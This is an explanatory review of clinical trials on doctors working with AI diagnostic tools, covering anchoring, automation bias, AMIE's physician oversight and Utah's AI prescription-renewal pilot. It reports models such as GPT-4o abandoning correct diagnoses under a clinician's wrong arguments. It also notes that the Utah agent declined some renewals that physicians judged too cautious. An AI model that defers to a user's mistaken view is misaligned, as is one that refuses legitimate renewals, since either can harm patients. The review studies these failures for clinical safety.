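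The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult the AI either before or after answering on their own. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group wrote their own answers using ordinary resources, pasted them into the chat along with the case, and then kept or revised them. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
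| AI-second physicians, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI-second physicians, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

In its abstract, the paper also gives 90% for the AI alone. Both figures were already in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The 90% may be a rounded median, because the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. Neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI alone.

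The difference of three percentage points between the two orders was not significant either, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. Those parts account for only 4 of the 19 points for each case, so the advantage was about a third of a point per case. AI-first physicians were about a minute faster, but the difference was significant only when the researchers left out six AI-second physicians who had not fully followed the instructions.

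These results don't show that the AI-first group reasoned better, because a physician who just copied the AI's answers would have scored about 87%. The AI-second group's improvement is easier to trace, because each physician's first answer was recorded. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. But some physicians might have improved just by looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without AI.

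The trial can't isolate the effect of the synthesis, either, because no group was assigned to use the AI without it. AI-second physicians saw the synthesis automatically, except in the 10% of cases where the model failed to produce it, while AI-first physicians could choose whether to see it. Comparing the result with the 2024 trial doesn't isolate the effect either, because the physicians differed too. About 39% of those in the new trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% who used ChatGPT that often in the earlier one.

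### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees or gives. A physician who reads an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before studying the case may look for signs of pneumonia and stop when she finds some. She can also anchor on her own first diagnosis and explain away AI output that conflicts with it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) measured anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with each image. The other eight had to enter provisional answers before seeing the results.

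The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look about equally convincing on the X-ray, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists reported them probably reflects the flag itself. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who first answered without the AI, the figures were 25% and 40%.

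The effect came mostly from less urgent findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

Answering first offered some protection against the AI's errors, but it also reduced the benefit of its correct results. These are the radiologists' accuracy rates for findings on which experts usually agree:

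| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

By these figures, showing the AI's results from the start is better than asking the doctor for an answer first only if the AI is right about more than two-thirds of the findings. This threshold is rough because the differences are small and uncertain. The AI in this study was right about 94% of all findings, which may be why the group that relied on it more did no worse overall (91% accuracy, compared with 90%).

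The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Some of the answers they kept were no doubt correct, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they probably also kept many errors that it could have corrected. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step took no additional time.

### When the AI follows the doctor

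Fogliato and colleagues' AI received only the X-ray, so the radiologist's opinion could not influence it. An LLM in a chat can receive the doctor's answer along with the case. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's input, then checked whether it had done so in 29 cases from each group.

In the AI-second cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when the model had seen only the case and its list was compared with that of a physician who had worked on the same case. The overlap in next steps was also higher in the AI-second cases, at 52% compared with 24%.

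This makes the synthesis less informative, because when a diagnosis is marked as proposed by both, one may have copied it from the other. If the model had copied pericarditis from the physician's list in the earlier example, the table would have shown agreement on all three of her diagnoses, and she might have taken the clot less seriously.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, studied how this affects accuracy in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each version listed possible diagnoses for each case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of an imagined clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. The expert's reasoning raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models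 could copy it. The mistaken reasoning lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning.

The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models after they had chosen a diagnosis:

| Model | Wrong at first, accepted the right diagnosis | Right at first, accepted a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
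| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | about 26% | about 6% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to nearly every argument, so a physician would have learned almost nothing from its agreement about whether she was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning usually kept its correct answers but also rejected about three-quarters of the correct arguments. A physician could treat its first answer as a second opinion, but discussing the case with it would seldom correct its mistakes.

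A mistaken doctor can have less influence on an AI if the doctor's notes admit uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's notes saying that the writer was not confident in the reasoning. Without the statement, mistaken notes had lowered the share of GPT-5's lists of diagnoses that included the right one from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement eliminated that loss and preserved the benefit of expert notes. But it was less reliable against the most dangerous advice, and GPT-5 still sometimes repeated next steps that reviewers thought could kill a patient.

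Keeping the physician's opinion out of the first request would be a more direct solution. The software could send the model only the case, hide the result until the physician had answered, and then ask for a comparison. Some physicians in the AI-second group did part of this by accident when they departed from their instructions and pasted in the case without their answers, but there were too few of them to show whether it helped.

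### Advice after the diagnosis or alongside it

One study did keep both first opinions independent, though it did not include a synthesis. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a diagnostic agent. PULSE generates several lists of possible diagnoses, combines them and searches the medical database PubMed for articles on the leading candidates. It then uses a summary of the articles to choose its final answer. The articles can help it decide between candidates but are less likely to reveal a diagnosis it never considered.

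The test used 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Working alone, PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of them, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw it from the start.

| | PULSE seen after a first diagnosis | PULSE seen from the start |
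|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE's answers | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |

Doctors who saw PULSE's output from the start agreed with it less than doctors who made their own diagnosis first, the opposite of what we would expect if anchoring on the AI were the main effect. One possible reason is that the junior specialists' first diagnoses were usually wrong, so they had more reason to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists did. Reviewing the output as a separate step may also have drawn more attention to it. But the two groups were small and only one included residents, so the difference may have little to do with the order of assessment.

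None of the five doctors who answered first ended up more accurate than PULSE. Of those who saw its output from the start, at least two were more accurate than PULSE, while others were much less accurate. Doctors who agree with an agent more often avoid some of their own errors, but they also have fewer chances to correct the agent's. For example, PULSE tended to choose rare or malignant diseases when the evidence did not require them, and a doctor who deferred to it would repeat that mistake.

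In a real consultation, an AI can also give advice before the doctor has finished gathering the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a copilot that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately difficult. The physicians had the copilot in 140 of the consultations, assigned at random.

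Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0% with it and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the copilot took 10.7% longer. The physicians without the copilot could not look anything up, which they could do in a normal clinic, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

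The copilot seemed to help most with hard cases, raising accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowering it by 8 points in the easiest. However, the researchers ranked difficulty by how often physicians without the copilot got each case wrong. A case that those physicians missed by chance would look hard and also make the copilot look useful, so the real contrast is probably smaller.

When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis as their first choice in 56% of consultations, compared with 39% for physicians who could not see it. Physicians would therefore have made many of these errors anyway, so the 56% figure overstates their over-reliance on the copilot. The 17-point difference has a confidence interval from −3 to 37 points, so the study can't show whether the copilot misled anyone.

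The copilot's opinion also depends on the doctor's, because it is based only on what comes up in the conversation, and the doctor decides what to ask. If she suspects pneumonia and never asks the man with chest pain about his legs, the copilot also lacks the information that would point to the clot. Its suggested questions could prompt her to ask, but only if she has time to read them while talking to the patient.

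### Alternatives to the chat window

Doctors may not read much of what a chatbot writes, whether they or the chatbot assess the patient first. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through two complex hospital cases with an LLM. In 86% of the observed sessions, clinicians used it to look up facts such as drug doses, not to discuss the decision. In 70%, they skimmed the answer for a particular word or number, and one clinician said, "I'm not actually reading all of this."

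This could help explain the 2024 result, since a physician who asks only about a dose never sees the model's full list of diagnoses. But in the later trial of treatment decisions by Goh and colleagues, which included 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 in a chat window scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, according to Rahdari and colleagues.

In the study by Rahdari and colleagues, the first seven clinicians could use the chat however they liked. The researchers asked the other five to begin one case by writing a note to a specialist, with a case summary and a question, and to use it as their prompt. These five read the model's answers more critically. They checked whether it had understood the main problem, and some objected to the order of its recommendations. The comparison included only twelve clinicians, and the researchers did not measure whether their decisions improved.

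Clinicians also commented on 14 designs for presenting the same kind of advice. They liked tables, cards and diagrams that showed all the options and their drawbacks at once, and disliked having to click or zoom to find information. Several rejected percentages for expressing uncertainty, and one did not know what to do with "a 63% confidence". Yet a design that gave each drug a match score was among the most popular, so they may have been objecting to numbers that didn't help them choose. Clinicians also thought spoken advice would be hard to use because they could not skim or return to it. The copilot in Madrid listens to speech but shows its advice on a screen, which avoids that problem.

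Writing a note first makes clinicians state the problem before they see the AI's assessment. However, clinicians writing to a specialist often name the diagnosis they suspect, which could bias the model's output in the way Lopez and colleagues describe. A note with only the findings and the question might avoid this, but neither study tested one.

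## What doctors do when the AI is wrong

In most of these trials, the AI was right more often than the doctors, so the results show little about how doctors handle its mistakes. Other researchers have studied this by planting mistakes in the AI's advice. Their experiments test an assumption behind most human-in-the-loop designs, that people will review the AI's output effectively and consistently. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always do so.

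Doctors clearly do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. It is less clear how much worse they do with wrong advice than with no advice, or whether an AI misleads them more than a colleague would.

### Planted errors in a randomized trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

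Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on their lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps.

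| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The confidence interval for the main result runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores average all six cases, but both groups had correct advice in three of them. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points.

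However, every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure only the harm from wrong recommendations. The error group also missed the correct recommendations that the other group received for the same cases. Suppose physicians scored 85% on those three cases with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 71% alone, the wrong advice caused half of the gap and the lack of correct advice caused the other half. If they would have scored 57% alone, the wrong advice did no harm.

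In the deferral experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw the model's wrong estimates did worse than clinicians working alone. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than none, though the trial in Pakistan can't show how much worse. Sánchez describes the evidence that relying on AI can impair performance as coming from single studies or studies with design limitations.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

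Qazi and colleagues attributed the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source, not just a machine, would have this effect. For example, a referral letter that names the wrong disease might mislead a physician in the same way.

The trial fits both readings, because all the planted errors came from the same source. To decide between them, researchers would have to give two groups of physicians the same wrong recommendation, telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that an experienced colleague did. A third group would work without advice. If both groups with advice did equally badly, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If the AI group did worse, some of the effect would be specific to machines. The researchers would also need to test correct advice under both labels, in case physicians simply follow one source more often.

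The closest existing evidence favors the reply. In the study of consultation advice, the AI label made almost no difference to whether internists followed the advice. But doctors who follow advice equally often with or without the label may not be equally good at rejecting it when it is wrong.

Warnings about AI should help if physicians trust it too much. But if any plausible mistake can mislead them, whatever its source, they need ways of checking that would also catch errors in a referral letter.

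### A classification that the outcomes contradicted

Under either reading, we might expect physicians to stop following bad advice once they saw it fail. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

Participants treated an imaginary disease with an imaginary drug that was still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was wrong in both experiments, because the drug had the same effect on everyone. In the first, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered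 with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
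| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average participant treated about ten fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients than of the others. Since the drug would have cured half of those ten, the label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

The label also affected what physicians could learn. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. They had a fairer comparison in the "low sensitivity" group, with about 17 treated and 13 untreated, and their average rating there was almost exactly right. But a lack of untreated patients can't explain the second experiment's results. Participants in that experiment left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, most of whom recovered anyway, and still rated a useless drug at 47.

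In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes toward AI and their ratings of the system's reliability had no significant effect on whom they treated. A hospital could not have identified the physicians vulnerable to the system's errors by asking how much they trusted it.

Physicians had some reason to follow the label. They had no knowledge of this disease to weigh against it, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The feedback was also harder to interpret than in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, and more like real treatment outcomes. A single patient's recovery proved nothing, so physicians had to notice a pattern across dozens of patients.

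Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same behavior in anonymous internet users, though they did not explicitly describe the classification as an AI's. Their result gives some support to Zwaan and colleagues' finding, but the two studies described the classification differently and had different kinds of participants.

### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarizes an article in which Rodman and Zwaan also argue that the useful question is whether a clinician and a model together do better than the clinician alone. An experiment in which the model is wrong in half of the cases is a poor way to answer that question, since few hospitals would use such a model.

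In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with an agent that made natural errors. The agent, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it judges the evidence insufficient. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

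Before revising, physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. These judgments were closely related to what they did next when they and CORA disagreed:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

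CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Relying on apparent support would therefore usually help a physician, but it would do little to help them catch a wrong answer with a plausible source.

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's, even though she was supposed to judge the source separately. Wrong answers with plausible sources may also have come from harder questions. The citations probably explain some of the difference between 35% and 92%, but perhaps not all of it.

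### Explanations for lay people and physicians

An LLM's explanations can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, at least to people without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

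The 623 lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Its advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, but the average conceals a large loss when it was wrong:

| Form of advice to lay people | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
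| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanations increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, without making the tradeoff worse. By these figures, AI advice would improve lay people's average accuracy if it were right more than about 61% of the time with an LLM explanation, or 63% without any explanation. The LLM explanations did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. In one case, the LLM justified a false diagnosis of melanoma by correctly pointing out that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match.

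The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was 17.7 points when they saw an LLM explanation and 25.8 when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of advice.

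Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and the lead author told Columbia that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had few correct answers to lose. If a physician replaced her wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, accuracy would stay the same even though the AI had misled her.

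The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong, than among the physicians. But this measure partly reflects skill. Each physician saw two or three images with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, about three-quarters of the physicians would have missed all of these images even without AI, and students with less knowledge of skin disease would probably have missed more.

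LLM explanations clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Explanations also helped the specialists in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In that experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

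| Format | GPT-4's first choice right | Gain over radiologists working alone | Wrong first choice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Part of that gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate in that format, and it was no longer significant in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The last column depends on four to seven wrong cases per format, but the ranked list still did surprisingly badly. Radiologists may have assumed that a model that listed five possibilities had already weighed the alternatives for them.

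### How much experience protects

Even before LLMs, experienced radiologists were prone to automation bias when reading mammograms with AI, according to research cited in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023). In the 2023 mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The least experienced doctors may benefit most from an AI's advice and also be harmed most when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases before and after seeing an LLM's ten suggestions. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, while specialists did not. When the model's list left out the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or did worse than before. The model made these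 errors itself, so the problem can appear even when researchers don't invent unusually persuasive mistakes.

### What might help

Training is the most common proposal, but there is little evidence for it. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also enrolled only people with AI training, so neither trial can show what the training contributed. Medical schools have begun to try shorter exercises, such as the lecture and chatbot session for second-year students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). To find out whether such courses work, researchers would have to assign participants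 to them at random and then test both groups using advice with planted errors.

**Showing physicians the AI's estimated accuracy** has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

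The trial tested the two cues together, but the case-specific rating probably accounted for most of the effect, since overall accuracy figures did not help participants in the study that Wang describes. Using different models to produce the rating also makes sense, since Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same mistake.

The benefit in a hospital could be smaller. When an agent is wrong in half of the cases, a warning has many chances to help, but with a more reliable agent, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, which could add to the kind of under-reliance seen in Kenya. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a physician less likely to resist it, as plausible citations seem to have done in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

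The skin study's researchers suggest requiring users to make a judgment before the AI points out other conditions to consider, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. In their experiment, people who saw the AI's advice first tended to defer to it more. Among physicians with LLM explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group, much as in the trials of who should assess the patient first.

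Answering before seeing the AI's advice also gives physicians only limited protection against wrong advice that looks well supported. All the physicians who worked with CORA answered first, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. The first answer does leave a record, so software could request a second human opinion whenever a physician changes it.

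**Filtering the AI's output** addresses mistakes that start with the doctor and that the model then repeats. Besides adding a statement of the clinician's uncertainty, Lopez and colleagues tried running each request 20 times and keeping only the clinician's suggestions that the model repeated in more than half of the runs. These are the average shares of harmful suggestions that the models repeated, grouped by how much harm reviewers thought they could do:

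| Possible harm | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The researchers tested the filter only in simulations, so it is unknown whether doctors would make better decisions with the filtered advice. Twenty runs also cost far more than one, and the filter could remove good advice that appears in only a few of them. It cannot remove a harmful suggestion that a model repeats in most runs. For 10 of the 21 model versions, the filter would have blocked every suggestion that reviewers thought could kill a patient, but for the other 11, some would still have got through.

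## Physician review of agents that talk to patients

In the experiments with planted errors, the AI advised a doctor who was working on the case. Some newer agents talk to the patient themselves, and a clinician reviews their work afterwards. In a Google study, a physician approved every plan before the patient heard it. In Utah, physicians check every prescription that an agent renews, but the state plans to let them check only a sample later. At Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, an agent answers calls to the nurses' phone line, and many of those calls never reach a nurse.

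### An agent that may not give advice

AMIE is Google's LLM system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that was not allowed to give individual medical advice, which they defined as telling patients their diagnosis or recommending tests, treatment or other steps suited to them.

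This version has three agents. The first interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to narrow the list, and summarizes the facts so the patient can correct them. The second checks each reply before the patient sees it and removes any advice. The third turns the conversation into a note with an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

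A physician then reviews the case on a screen that shows the full conversation beside the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

AMIE could ask the 58-year-old man with chest pain about his calf and put a lung clot at the top of its list of possible diagnoses, but it was not allowed to tell him this. Under the study's definition, even telling him to go to an emergency department would probably count as individual advice. A clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies or a physician who could review such cases within minutes.

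Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Only half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle on their own. The clinicians followed the same rule as AMIE against giving advice. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and a third group of physicians graded the results.

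| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis right (graded by an LLM) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

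AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most measures, but the histories it took were incomplete. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners thought a clinician should ask about, while the two groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians because they had to work in an unfamiliar way. Physicians normally explain what they think during a visit, which may be why they broke the rule against giving advice most often.

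The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some of the drafts left little to improve. Reviewers also tended to shorten AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and this may have lowered some grades. Algorithm aversion can't explain the worse diagnoses, because the reviewers didn't know which drafts came from AMIE.

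The graders considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. Their more common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note properly, while AMIE had collected too little information in just 6.7% of cases. For both AMIE and clinicians, reviewers often added that the patient needed more urgent or more specialized care, a correction that could matter more than any other for a patient with a lung clot.

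Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text, so a physician could review five cases in the time it takes to interview three patients. The consultation times come from an earlier study of typed conversations, and a clinic would save less time if spoken visits are faster than typed ones. Because the patients were actors, the study can't show how well the design works with real patients, some of whom need an answer quickly.

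### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an agent that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah permits this through a program that temporarily waives some state rules so companies can test AI products. The 12-month pilot began in January 2026 under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

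A patient verifies their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit the guidelines, the agent approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment.

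The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and controlled substances such as opioids.

The agent must pass a request to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is complex, raises a safety concern or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

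The agreement required a physician to check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they went to a pharmacy. It also provided for three phases of review, which the Utah Department of Commerce later described in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before its release. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the agent issues them. In the third, they review only a random sample. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

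*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the agent as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The agent is meant to do this in the later phases, but it was not yet doing so when the article appeared in July.

### What the medical board objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, so refills are not routine paperwork. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without this review could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

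The state refused the next day. It pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

The policy office's May memorandum partly supports each side. The office argues that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. But the office concedes that a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's agent handles.

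The pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. If the man with the lung clot asked to renew apixaban, his blood thinner, the record would show the drug and dose but not that his kidney function had worsened or that he was about to have lung surgery. If he didn't mention the surgery, a physician who reviewed only what the agent had collected would miss it too.

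The office proposed several changes:

- Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the agent should ask about bleeding, new drugs that interact with them and planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a physician.
- Patients on these drugs should see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from its list.
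- Doctronic should recommend that patients either share their health record or have a free video or phone visit, but patients may decline both.

The office decided not to require the health record, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that the pilot already excluded the drugs for which the record matters most. That argument is hard to reconcile with the office's own proposals, which call for laboratory results before some of the remaining drugs can be renewed.

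### The first results from Utah

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Agent's recommendation | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Don't renew | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought the agent was too cautious) |

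When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually approved the renewal. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the renewals that the agent recommended. This figure favors the agent because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first one disagreed with it. A second physician might also have disagreed with some of the renewals that the first one approved.

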